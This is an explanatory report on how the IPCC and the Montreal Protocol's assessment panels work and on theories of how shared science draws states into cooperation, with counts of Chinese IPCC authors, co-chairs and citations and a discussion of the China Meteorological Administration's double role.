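# Chinese participation in scientific assessment bodies and cooperation on global threats

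## How scientific assessment bodies work and where governments enter

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the state of research for governments, without doing new research. The best-known body producing these reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first in 1990. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has three assessment panels. More recently, governments have backed similar work on artificial intelligence through the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel. Chinese experts have taken part in all of these.

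China is the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, so a climate agreement without it achieves little. Some observers credit the assessment bodies with drawing China into cooperation and want to repeat this elsewhere. Others think money, trade and domestic interests drew China in, and that the science had little influence. A government may take part in an assessment by helping to set the report's outline, nominating its authors, commenting on drafts or negotiating the final wording. The climate and ozone bodies differ considerably in which of these they allow.

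### Why states commission assessments

No ministry can read all the research in a field such as climate science. *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a study of how IPCC authors work that draws on interviews, cites a count of climate publications that grew from 2,467 in 1992–1996 to 27,055 in 2007–2011. A government could ask its own academy to review this research, but a joint report also gives states a single account of the facts before they negotiate.

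That only works if the states believe the account. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, said that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part. An IPCC contributor whom Adam Standring quotes in De Pryck and Hulme's *Participation* (2022) said that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on any aspect of climate change, but it would have a fraction of the impact. Standring argues that the reports' influence depends as much on governments accepting them as on their accuracy. So the IPCC recruits widely partly to get its findings accepted, though governments that accept a finding may not act on it.

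### From outline to author list

The IPCC is open to every member state of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), and the members make all major decisions in plenary, according to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*. Its three Working Groups cover physical science (I), impacts and adaptation (II), and mitigation (III). Scientists serving as co-chairs jointly lead each group and head its elected committee, called the Bureau. The IPCC's rules of procedure, as amended in 2013, set out each step in producing a report (IPCC, 2018).

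Work on a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the participants, and the Working Group's Bureau selects from the nominees. The Panel, made up of government delegations meeting in plenary, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments are therefore involved before any authors are. *Governmental Approval*, a study of their role, describes struggles over the outline in which some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel". The agreed outline still leaves authors much leeway in how they treat each topic.

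Next the secretariat asks for nominations. In each country a focal point, the government office that handles IPCC business, circulates the call, collects applications and sends in a government-approved list. Practice varies a lot. For the fifth assessment, which came out in 2013 and 2014, Britain's energy ministry received 154 applications, had a small panel review them and forwarded every one. Other focal points choose among the applicants first, and Standring notes that this can become political, as when rival institutions each claim to hold the real expertise or officials wonder whether an expert will agree with government policy. In a 2010 review, scientists from developing countries said that political considerations sometimes outweighed qualifications.

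Some countries nominate no experts. When the IPCC surveyed its members, half of the responding focal points from developing countries and economies in transition had nominated none for the 2007 report. Only 38 of 194 members responded, and they were probably the more engaged ones, so the true share may well have been higher.

The Working Group's Bureau makes the final choice, with help from its permanent staff, the technical support unit. The Bureau can add experts from outside the lists whom it knows from their publications. Scientists have also joined through an international organisation or another country's focal point. A government therefore cannot guarantee a scientist a seat, or fully exclude one by leaving them off its list.

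Staff first screen nominees for scientific standing using publication records and citation scores, which favour people who write in English at well-known universities. The Bureau must then aim for a range of views, a balance of men and women, a mix of new and experienced authors, and a geographical spread. Each team must have at least one author from a developing country and normally has two or more. About one nominee in four is selected (831 of 3,598 for the fifth assessment and 721 of 2,858 for the sixth, according to De Pryck and Hulme).

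The people chosen have one of three jobs. A coordinating lead author runs a major section of the report, in practice a chapter. Lead authors write its parts, mostly by synthesising published work, and may enlist contributing authors to supply passages, graphs or data. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who check that the authors properly consider every substantive comment but do no drafting themselves. They also advise lead authors on contentious issues, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's guide to the process (2025).

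### Drafting, review and approval

Authors work from the published literature and give priority to peer-reviewed research. They may cite a source in a language other than English only if they can supply an English summary or abstract. This rule matters for China, which has a large scientific literature in Chinese.

Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, normally for eight weeks, while governments receive it for information only. The second draft goes to both experts and governments, and each government returns one integrated set of comments through its focal point. Lead authors must consider these comments but need not accept them, since they remain responsible for the chapters. They must also record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus. After the Panel accepts a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so historians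 can see who requested which changes.

At the end of the process, delegations give the long chapters only "acceptance", meaning they agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through it line by line. The cover must carry the words "not approved in detail". The Summary for Policymakers, the short text that officials and journalists read, needs "approval", and this is where governments have real power over wording.

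The co-chairs are responsible for drafting the summary. Governments comment in writing on a revised version, and their delegations then meet, with authors present, to agree on the text by consensus, sentence by sentence. The IPCC's Synthesis Report draws the Working Groups' volumes together. Delegations have five to seven working days to approve its summary of five to ten pages line by line and adopt a longer text of 30 to 50 pages section by section.

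Two rules limit what a delegation can do with this power. First, the summary must be consistent with the chapters, and the coordinating lead authors are present to be consulted on this. A delegation may get a sentence softened, qualified or cut, but it should not be able to insert one that the chapters contradict. Second, once a Working Group has approved its summary, the full Panel can note substantial disagreements but cannot change the text, so a government that loses an argument in the Working Group cannot reverse the result in the Panel.

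Lead authors may change the chapters after acceptance where needed to match the summary, though they must list these changes in writing. Wording that delegations agreed in plenary can therefore end up in text that scientists wrote.

A government that takes part in approving a summary agrees to every sentence, so it will find it awkward to dispute the science in later negotiations. But approval also gives governments a chance to remove findings they would want to dispute, and delegations, including China's, have done so. A government's approval of a summary therefore doesn't by itself prove that the science persuaded it.

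### Confidence language

IPCC authors use two scales of fixed terms to show how sure they are of their findings, and readers often confuse the two. Likelihood terms give the probability of an outcome. "Likely" means at least about two chances in three, and "very likely" means at least nine in ten. Confidence terms express how much the authors trust a finding.

In 2007 the confidence terms carried odds as well. The guidance notes for that year's report, which the US Environmental Protection Agency reprinted in EPA's *IPCC Principles and Procedures* (2016), set them as follows:

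| Term in 2007 | Chance that the statement is correct |
|---|---|
| Very high confidence | At least 9 in 10 |
| High confidence | About 8 in 10 |
| Medium confidence | About 5 in 10 |
| Low confidence | About 2 in 10 |
| Very low confidence | Less than 1 in 10 |

On that scale, a reader should have expected roughly two of every ten high-confidence statements to turn out wrong.

The IPCC later dropped the odds but kept the five terms. Authors now choose a term mainly by judging how strong the evidence is and how much the literature agrees. A finding gets "high confidence" if many good studies support it, and "low" if there are only a few and they conflict. This lets authors grade findings that can't sensibly be given a probability, such as how well a type of policy works. It also leaves more to judgement, which gives delegations more to argue about, since they can ask for "medium" instead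 of "high" without denying the finding.

### The three ozone panels

The states that have joined the Montreal Protocol provided for assessment panels in one of their earliest decisions, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on establishment and organisation of assessment panels*. There are now three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the ozone layer and the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss and the resulting increase in ultraviolet radiation affect living things and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel assesses substitutes for the controlled chemicals and the cost of switching to them.

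The panels' subjects partly overlap. When the parties asked about emissions of HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that some chemical plants emit as a by-product, both the science panel and the technology panel reported back, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Plenary presentations*.

The technology panel has the most direct role in funding of the three panels. It most recently estimated that the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of meeting the Protocol, will need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that governments took that range into their talks at the 38th Meeting of the Parties in Kigali. The parties control this panel more closely than the other two, as one would expect given its role in funding. Most of their decisions on nominations, membership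 and conflicts of interest concern it alone. Parties nominate its members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them.

The parties appoint the science panel's co-chairs and agree on areas of focus for each four-yearly report. The co-chairs and a steering committee then recruit the authors. Parties may suggest names, but the process has no equivalent of the IPCC's government-approved lists. The co-chairs of the 2026 assessment are Lucy Carpenter of the University of York, David Fahey of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Kenneth Jucks of NASA and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda.

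WMO and the UN Environment Programme co-sponsor the report, which "assembles and assesses the best available scientific knowledge", according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The 2022 edition projected that under current policies the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes these assessments as direct scientific input to the treaty process.

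The timetable NOAA published for the 2026 edition shows who settles the text. The organisers had lead authors in place in 2024 and assembled the chapter teams early in 2025. The steering committee and outside reviewers each read two drafts, with the last external review in late April 2026. The assessment team had already met in March to draft the main messages of the Executive Summary, the ozone counterpart of the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers. A full draft of the summary was due in June. A "Panel Review Meeting" on it was scheduled for 20–24 July in Geneva, and the summary was to go to the Ozone Secretariat in September.

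That July week is the nearest thing to an IPCC approval session, but it looks quite different. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* calls it the "Final Author Meeting", and WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* describes its purpose as finalising the assessment. Neither mentions government delegations, and the timetable has no stage at which a delegation could request a change in wording. The conclusion that delegations cannot make such requests is an inference from the schedule, since none of these documents explicitly forbids them. Two of the four co-chairs work for US federal agencies, but they are there as scientists, and no state has to consent to the wording. The 55-page Executive Summary has been published, and the core report is due at the end of 2026.

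When China joins in approving an IPCC summary, its government agrees to the text. Chinese scientists who help to write an ozone assessment do not commit their government to its findings, so the assessment can influence Beijing only through those scientists or through the later meetings of the parties.

Funding differs less between the IPCC and the ozone assessments. Neither pays its authors, so their employers in effect pay for their time. Governments finance the IPCC through voluntary contributions, part of which covers travel for authors from developing countries. The ozone treaty's trust fund pays for similar travel, and NOAA lends editorial and support staff to the science assessment.

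| | IPCC | Ozone panels |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Government focal points and observer organisations; the Bureau can add names | Technology panel: the parties. Science panel: co-chairs and steering committee recruit authors, with suggestions from parties |
| Who writes | Coordinating lead authors and lead authors; co-chairs are responsible for the summary | Panel members; for the science assessment, lead authors and their chapter teams |
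| Who can change the text | Authors, for the chapters; government delegations, line by line, for the Summary for Policymakers | Authors, after expert review; the 2026 science timetable has no stage for delegations |
| Who pays | Governments, through voluntary contributions; authors' employers | Sponsoring agencies, the treaty's trust fund and authors' employers |

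## Theories of how shared science produces cooperation

In political science, a regime is the set of treaties, rules and institutions through which states govern one problem. Political scientists disagree about why states create regimes. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996) sorts the explanations into three schools, which stress states' interests, the distribution of power among states, or knowledge. Assessment bodies matter most to the knowledge school. Its best-known theory is that of the American political scientist Peter Haas, and much later work on ozone and climate politics began as criticism of it.

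### Haas's theory of expert influence

In his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) objected that many theories assumed a state's interests were already known. He thought this was often untrue of technical problems. A government deciding whether to restrict a refrigerant needs to know what the gas does to the atmosphere, how that will affect its people and what happens if other countries keep using it. Without this information, its leaders can't say which outcome they would prefer.

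Haas's theory begins with that uncertainty. Leaders who do not understand a problem look for someone who does, but habit is strong and it often takes a crisis to make them ask. Scientists' own findings sometimes cause the shock. After a shock, leaders may not know who their allies are or which policy would help keep them in power, and ordinary procedures can break down. Leaders then need a description of how a physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it.

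Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), his study of the ozone treaty in the same issue, shows how deep the uncertainty was. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and most models of the time included about 150 of these or fewer. The forecasts also depended heavily on guesses about how fast industry's emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would grow. The projected harm to health was 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

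Experts supply the advice. Haas called a suitable group of them an epistemic community, which he defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members have four things in common:

1. Values that give them a reason to act on the problem.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out how different policies would affect it.
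3. Tests of validity, meaning that they agree on what counts as good evidence in their field.
4. A policy aim, which they pursue because they believe it will improve human welfare.

These requirements exclude many groups of scientists. Chemists who agree about reactions in the stratosphere, but not about whether to do anything, are not an epistemic community. Scientists do not become one just by writing an IPCC report together, since the Bureau has to choose them partly for their range of views. The campaigners for CFC controls evidently shared values as well as an understanding of the chemistry. A scientist at a campaigning organisation, whom Haas interviewed in 1988, called opponents of the controls "Martians" with "a different standard of values".

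The experts' influence lasts longer once they hold posts in national ministries and international secretariats. An expert inside a ministry can shape a policy before the minister sees it and does not have to wait for the next crisis to be heard. Such posts became more common between 1972 and 1982, when the governments of 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources.

Policies then converge because members of the community in different capitals give their governments the same explanation. Members may tell leaders directly where the national interest lies, or point out features of the problem and let leaders draw their own conclusions. A government that has changed its mind may then influence others. Haas thought the resulting habits of cooperation could survive even if no state remained powerful enough to enforce them.

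He did not claim that experts usually get their way. He cited research on American policy that found scientists' influence slight and short-lived, and he accepted that the balance of power among states limits what any network can achieve. G. John Ikenberry, writing in the same issue about the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters somewhat removed from political controversy. To judge whether experts had made a difference, the contributors compared policymakers' beliefs and behaviour over time within one country, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not.

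### How Haas explains the ozone treaty

Scientists first linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974. Manufacturers disputed the evidence for about a decade, researchers reported the "ozone hole" over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Haas attributes part of the treaty's timing and strictness to a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers. Its members collected the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. They worked partly by persuading individuals and partly by gaining control of decision-making channels.

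In his account, the scientists' most important success was persuading the United States government and DuPont, the American company that made more CFCs than any other. Once these two favoured controls, other governments and firms had to decide in changed circumstances, whether or not the scientists had persuaded them too.

This last point makes the theory harder to apply to China. China could have joined the treaty because American policy and the largest manufacturer's plans had changed the market and the diplomacy around it. Experts would then deserve part of the credit, even if no Chinese scientist had taken part in an assessment and no Chinese leader had changed his mind about ozone. Haas's theory thus allows for a direct route to cooperation, through a country's own experts, and an indirect one, through other countries. Only the direct route gives a reason to expect that more seats for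 Chinese scientists would make China more cooperative.

Haas based the ozone study on more than 35 interviews he conducted between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN Environment Programme has its headquarters. He also used files from that programme and the US State Department. The study is good evidence of how officials in those places saw the negotiations, but he did no interviews in Beijing, so it is poor evidence about decisions made there.

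### Rival explanations of the same events

In *Ozone discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin doubts that knowledge reached the negotiators in a neutral form. She gives a central part to "knowledge brokers", the intermediaries who translate research for policymakers. Interests affect which findings these brokers stress and how they describe them. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of the book on India Environment Portal, she sees knowledge and power as acting on each other, which makes framing and interpretation central.

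Framing could enter the CFC forecasts through the choice of a growth rate for emissions. A manufacturer who expected slow growth and a campaigner who expected fast growth could run the same model and report very different amounts of harm without either misstating the chemistry.

*Knowledge, power and order in the construction of environmental politics*, a chapter on the IPCC's early history, groups Litfin with Maarten Hajer, who studied acid rain. It credits such critics of Haas with drawing attention to power and who holds it. Their approach is harder to test than his because almost any sequence of events fits a theory in which interests and knowledge shape each other. Litfin's work is more useful here as a warning about evidence, because a Chinese official who cites an IPCC finding may have picked it to support a decision already made.

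Reiner Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* compares ozone and climate politics to find lessons for forestry. It objects to explanations that rest on expertise alone, and treats national interests and sovereignty as no less important than knowledge about a common good. The timing of the ozone and climate agreements supports this view. Governments acted on ozone before scientists fully agreed. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a month before the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told the US Congress that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial gases were largely responsible for the changes over Antarctica. On climate, scientific agreement wasn't enough to make governments do much. The IPCC declared itself certain in 1990 that human emissions were building up greenhouse gases and would warm the earth's surface, but by the end of 1991 states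 had still not agreed on a regime, and the convention they signed in 1992 set no binding limits on emissions.

In *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis that follows both problems to 1991, Rowlands explains the contrast by arguing that a regime needs scientific consensus, domestic costs that governments find tolerable, and terms that are fair between rich and poor countries. None of these conditions is sufficient alone. On climate, some industrialised states still found the costs intolerable in 1991, and rich and poor states were still arguing about fairness. Rowlands thought that pressure groups, public opinion, energetic individuals and a solid international political system could speed up agreement, but that a regime could form without any one of them.

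Rowlands and Grundmann disagree partly over the meaning of "consensus". Rowlands describes scientific opinion on CFCs as growing more united from 1985 until 1991, so whether consensus was "necessary" for a treaty signed in 1987 depends on how much agreement counts as consensus. His argument also affects how to ask about China. If science and money were both necessary, neither was enough alone, but one can still ask which came last. In the ozone case, he says poor countries' demands were met in 1989 and 1990, two or three years after the signing.

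Robert Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* focuses on the role of companies. It deals mainly with 1988 to 1995, when governments turned a treaty that limited CFCs into one that eliminated them. Governments needed substitutes to do this but never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find them, so they depended on the chemical companies to tell them how fast a phase-out could go.

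DuPont spent about $70 million on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. It revived the programme in 1986, when it broke with the rest of the industry and backed an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions. It spent more than $30 million on the programme in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Many observers suspected that it wanted a treaty because one would create a market it was well placed to supply.

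Falkner's best evidence comes from a later dispute over two families of CFC substitutes. HCFCs harm the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and chemists thought HFCs did not harm it at all. DuPont and the French company Elf Atochem expanded production of HCFCs while developing HFCs. Britain's ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and urged the British government to do the same. Government positions then began to divide in much the same way, although all these governments had access to the same science. The Europeans, except France, campaigned for an early end to some of the transitional chemicals, while the United States, which had led the push against CFCs, gave up its leading role. Scientists had warned as early as 1988 that the most common HCFC might soon prove unacceptable, but officials and companies largely ignored them.

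Haas and Falkner both cite DuPont's change of position as support for their accounts, though Falkner grants that the industry's leaders began to shift in response to growing scientific evidence. Most plausibly, the science made some regulation hard to avoid, and DuPont's lead in substitutes made regulation attractive. Only the company's internal records could show which mattered more. Haas mostly explains why there was a treaty in 1987, while Falkner mostly explains why it became stricter afterwards.

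Radoslav Dimitrov, another political scientist, compared two problems on which states had created regimes, ozone depletion and cross-border air pollution, with two on which they had failed to, deforestation and the decline of coral reefs. He found that knowledge of a problem's consequences across borders mattered far more to whether states created a regime than knowledge of its extent or causes. Governments knew a good deal about how fast forests were disappearing and why, but had little firm evidence of how felling in one country affected others. A government that cannot tell how other countries' behaviour harms it has little reason to bargain with them to change it.

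Four cases cannot rule out other explanations. Forests, for example, stand on national territory and earn export income, which would make governments reluctant to accept a treaty regardless of the scientific findings. Still, Dimitrov's result makes the expert account more precise. An assessment should influence China if it shows harm passing between China and other countries, but should have much less effect if it only measures a problem or traces its causes.

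### Johnston on how institutions changed Chinese officials

Haas, Litfin and Falkner wrote mainly about Western governments and firms. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on Chinese foreign policy, studied whether taking part in international bodies changes Chinese officials. *Social States* (Johnston 2007) follows Chinese diplomats from 1980 to 2000 in four settings: the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear test ban, the Convention on Conventional Weapons and the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific states discuss security. He concluded that growing contact with other delegations led Chinese officials to accept more cooperative arms control commitments, including ones that constrained China.

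He distinguishes three ways this can happen. In mimicking, newcomers copy what others do because they don't yet know how the institution works. In social influence, a delegation goes along with the group to gain standing or avoid shame, without changing its mind. In persuasion, officials come to believe that the policy is right.

Copying, social pressure and persuasion could all lead a delegate to vote for the same text, so an observer cannot identify the cause from the vote alone. Other behaviour should differ depending on the cause. Officials who are copying will adopt forms and procedures early, before they have worked out what China gains from them. Those responding to pressure should give way most often when China is isolated and others are watching. Officials who have been persuaded by an argument should keep making it in Beijing when no foreigners are present.

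Johnston's arms control cases are well suited to isolating social effects. Arms control treaties restrict a state's power and seldom come with payments, so money is a weak explanation for China's consent. Social effects are much harder to isolate in ozone and climate agreements, which can bring funds, technology and access to markets.

Johnston's findings apply only in part to assessment bodies. Diplomats speak for their government and report to it, so a change in their views can affect policy fairly directly, while a Chinese atmospheric chemist who changes her mind may not have access to a minister. His study also ends in 2000, when China was much newer to such institutions. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) points out that influence can run in both directions, citing later work in which Johnston found that China and the United States each accept some parts of the liberal international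 order and contest others. A delegation that has learned how an IPCC approval session works can use that knowledge to defend a finding or to weaken one.

### What the theory assumes about a one-party state

The Chinese government nominates the country's IPCC candidates, and most of them work for state-run universities and institutes. Haas's theory can still apply to China, but this requires several assumptions that are easier to make about the United States or Britain.

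One assumption behind these theories is that Chinese scientists judge evidence by the standards of their field even when the result embarrasses their employer. Haas recognised that government scientists in any country may find this difficult, writing that a common faith in scientific method does not guarantee their solidarity or make them immune to pressure from the institutions they work in. The pressure is presumably greater where a scientist who falls out with the state has few other places to work.

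A separate problem is that officials may nominate only scientists whose views they already share, in which case the scientists and the government will agree without either having persuaded the other. At the IPCC, the Bureau can add authors from outside the official lists, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Findings must also reach the leadership. A scientist reports to an institute, the institute to a ministry and the ministry to the leadership, and at each stage someone may prefer to withhold unwelcome news. American scientists could bypass their superiors. McElroy testified publicly to Congress, and the *Boston Globe* reported it. Two ozone bills were before the Senate in 1987, and the American negotiator Richard Benedick told a hearing that they had helped him seek a strong treaty. Chinese scientists have had no independent legislature or opposition press to turn to, which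 makes the official channel far more important.

Finally, leaders must be open to learning what their interests are. Haas's contributors disagreed about whether leaders are this open, even in democracies. Some, drawing on organisation theory, expected leaders to defer to anyone who could give credible technical advice, while others expected them to defer only to advice that served goals they already had. If the second view holds in China, experts may affect how the government pursues growth or stability but will not change how much it values them.

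A one-party state could also make it easier for experts to influence policy. Its scientists may already hold the government posts that Haas's experts had to win. They need to convince only a few people, who can then commit the country without seeking votes in a divided legislature. The theory therefore predicts that Chinese experts' influence will be more uneven than that of American experts and harder for outsiders to detect, but not necessarily weaker. It will be strong when a senior official takes up a finding and close to nothing when none does.

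### Four links from participation to cooperation

The direct route from participation in assessments to greater Chinese cooperation has four steps: Chinese scientists take part, their findings reach leaders, the leaders revise their view of China's interest, and China accepts obligations and keeps them. If any step fails, China may still cooperate, but not because of its participation.

Counts of authors and posts can show that Chinese scientists take part, but a high count fits every explanation, since a government will send people whether it wants prestige or wants to protect its coal industry. The scientists' behaviour is more informative. The expert account requires working researchers who draft chapters, return for later reports, publish with foreign colleagues and sometimes defend a finding that their own government has criticised. If the motive is reputation, the government should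 care more about visible positions such as co-chair than about ordinary authorship. If money explains attendance, numbers should rise and fall with travel funds and research grants. A government guarding its trade interests would be likely to concentrate on the chapters and panels that deal with costs and technology.

Testing whether findings reach leaders requires briefing papers, memoirs, interviews, or records of scientists sitting on the committees that advise the leadership. A briefing on what ozone loss or warming would do to Chinese health and harvests supports the expert account, while one on lost exports or available grants supports its rivals. But even a briefing on health and harvests doesn't show that participation mattered, because leaders might have learned the same facts from a translation of the published assessment or from Chinese research unconnected with the international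 body. To credit participation, researchers would have to find something the participants brought home that the published report would not have supplied, such as an understanding of how firm a conclusion was or personal trust in the people who had reached it.

The third link is the hardest to observe, since governments give scientific reasons for decisions they took on other grounds. Researchers have to rely largely on the order of events and on what China does when circumstances change. The rival accounts lead to different expectations:

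| What moves China's leaders | What should come shortly before the change | What China should do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert findings | New evidence that Chinese experts pass upward, above all evidence of harm crossing borders | Keep to the policy at home and abroad, and tighten it if the evidence worsens |
| Money | An offer to pay the costs, or a larger one | Do what the funds cover, and slacken when they end |
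| Trade | A threat to exports, or an affordable substitute | Act first in export industries, and more slowly in goods for the home market |
| Reputation | Isolation in a negotiation, or an event that puts China on show | Do most where foreigners can see it |

Timing can mislead when several things change at once. Between 1985 and 1990, for example, the evidence on ozone depletion grew stronger, substitutes appeared, and rich countries agreed to provide funds. The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different behavior. If China accepted a costly limit before anyone offered funds, money would be a poor explanation. If it had the same scientific advice for years and accepted the limit within months of an offer, the advice was at most a background condition. Statements made in private or to a domestic audience are better evidence than speeches to foreigners.

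The last link has two parts, signing a treaty and complying with it. Signing is easy and brings immediate credit, so it is the weaker evidence of what leaders believe. Compliance costs money year after year. If it continued after payments stopped, in factories that sell only within China and that no foreign inspector visits, that would be strong evidence that leaders had come to see the obligation as in China's interest. It would not show that scientists had convinced them, since by then the substitute for a banned chemical might simply be cheaper. Breaches are also ambiguous, because a factory that secretly makes a banned chemical may be defying a government that wants it to stop. How leaders respond when shown evidence of a breach is a better guide to what they believe than the breach itself.

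## Counts of Chinese authors, chairs and citations

About one in 23 of the IPCC's current authors works in China, up from about one in 34 in 1990. The Chinese figures for the early cycles come from *China's participation in and contribution to IPCC* (Gao 2019). Gao Yun is a senior official at the China Meteorological Administration, the state weather service, where she has long organised the country's IPCC work. Her position and the Administration's funding of the article are reasons to be wary of her praise for China's role, but her author numbers are easy to check against the lists the IPCC publishes.

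### Authors

Gao counted co-chairs, coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors. She found 3 from China in the Working Group reports of the first cycle, 43 in the fifth and 37 in the sixth. These figures exclude contributing authors, of whom China had six in the first cycle.

Calculating shares from these numbers requires totals for all countries, which Tandon (2023) compiled for the climate news site Carbon Brief in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. The Chinese and American figures for the seventh cycle, whose authors are still at work, are from Tandon (2025), *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*. The IPCC's own total for that cycle is 664, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

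| Assessment | Authors from China | All authors | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 3 | 103 | 2.9% | Almost 30% |
| Fifth (2013–14) | 43 | 819 | 5.3% | No comparable figure |
| Sixth (2021–22) | 37 | 723 | 5.1% | About 10% |
| Seventh (under way) | 29 | 664 | 4.4% | 8.3% |

The shares are approximate. Tandon leaves out co-chairs, whom Gao includes, and adding the three Working Groups together counts a few people twice. In 1990, one more Chinese author would have raised the share by a percentage point.

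Gao stresses the rise from 3 to 43 Chinese authors, a fourteenfold increase. But the author teams grew eightfold over the same period, so China's share nearly doubled. That share has since slipped, and China now ranks fifth, behind Britain (59 authors), the United States (55), Australia (34) and Germany (32).

Part of the drop from 37 to 29 may come from different counting methods. Tandon assigns authors to the country where they work, so a Chinese citizen at Imperial College London counts as British. Gao doesn't say whether she counted by workplace or nationality. If the drop is real, Beijing may have nominated fewer people, or the IPCC's Bureau may have chosen fewer of them. The cause is unclear because neither Tandon nor Gao gives the number of Chinese nominees. Competition from rich countries is an unlikely explanation, since a record 42% of seventh-cycle authors work in the global south.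 Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told Inside Climate News that scientists from countries "like China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya" were coming through in much greater numbers, but the author lists don't show this for China.

Gao's count of Chinese authors in the sixth cycle rises from 37 to 60 when it includes technical papers and the special reports that the IPCC publishes between its main assessments. Tandon puts the cycle's total at almost 1,000 authors, which would make the Chinese share about 6%.

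Across all six IPCC assessments and five special reports, Tandon counted 178 appointments for China, 699 for the United States, 337 for Britain and 201 for Germany. Someone who worked on three reports counts three times. Gao counted individuals and found 148 Chinese scientists who had served on a writing team. If the two counts cover roughly the same reports, no more than about 30 of the 148 can have served more than once. So few repeat participants would be a weak basis for the lasting expert network that Haas's theory requires. The comparison is rough, though, and the IPCC deliberately brings in new authors each time.

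### Citations

According to a count by the Meteorological Administration's library, Chinese literature made up 2.8% of the works cited on physical science in the fifth assessment, 1.7% on impacts and adaptation, and 1.6% on mitigation. Gao calls this a significant increase over the previous four assessments, but she does not say whether "Chinese literature" means work by researchers in China or work published in Chinese.

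Under either interpretation, China had a larger share of the authors (5.3%) than of the literature they cited. Some of this gap exists because the Bureau must spread author places geographically, while no such rule applies to references. The need for an English summary probably also holds down citations of papers in Chinese. The figures are more than ten years old and probably lower than today's, since Skea has noted that a growing proportion of the climate literature comes from China.

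### Co-chairs

China has been much more prominent in the leadership of Working Group I, on physical science. Each Working Group has two co-chairs, whom governments elect for one assessment cycle. A Chinese scientist has held one of the two Group I posts in every cycle since the third:

- Ding Yihui, third assessment
- Qin Dahe, fourth and fifth assessments
- Zhai Panmao, sixth assessment
- Zhang Xiaoye, seventh assessment

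The first three names are in Gao's article, and Xinhua's *China indispensable in global climate governance, says IPCC chair* (2025) adds Zhang.

Gao names no Chinese co-chair of Group II (impacts and adaptation) or Group III (mitigation), and an official in her position would be unlikely to omit one. In the seventh cycle, those posts went to scientists from the Netherlands, Singapore, the United States and Malaysia.

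China has kept its co-chair while its author numbers have fallen, as one would expect if it took part mainly for its reputation. But the citation figures suggest a simpler explanation for the co-chair, that Chinese research was strongest in physical science. The record fits less well with the idea that China joined to protect its industries, because it would then have sought a post in Group III, which covers the cost of cutting emissions. Even so, a government's delegation can contest the Group III summary without having a co-chair.

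### The Meteorological Administration's double role

Zou Jingmeng, a former head of the China Meteorological Administration, was president of the WMO in the late 1980s and, in Gao's account, campaigned for the IPCC's creation in 1988. Since then, every head of the Administration has served as China's IPCC focal point, handling the country's nominations and comments.

The Administration also employs many of the scientists concerned. Ding worked at its National Climate Centre, and Zhai and Zhang at its research academy. Qin ran the Administration from 2000 to 2007, which covers most of his first term as co-chair. If Gao is right that every head has been the focal point, Qin was responsible for China's official comments on a report he was jointly leading.

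Neither role is unique to China. Tandon notes that focal points are often ministries of environment, climate or meteorology, and government laboratories supply authors in many countries. The American agency NOAA has 44 entries in her database, more than any other institution. The Meteorological Administration has only 5 of the 29 Chinese authors in the seventh cycle, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences has the most entries of any Chinese institution over the IPCC's history, with 22. The Meteorological Administration stands out because this one agency has nominated the authors, employed the co-chairs and collected the government's objections for more than 30 years.

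This arrangement makes it easier for findings to reach the government. A co-chair who works for the focal point is already inside the bureaucracy, and officials in Beijing listened to both Ding and Qin. The arrangement also increases the risk that the government will nominate people who already agree with it.

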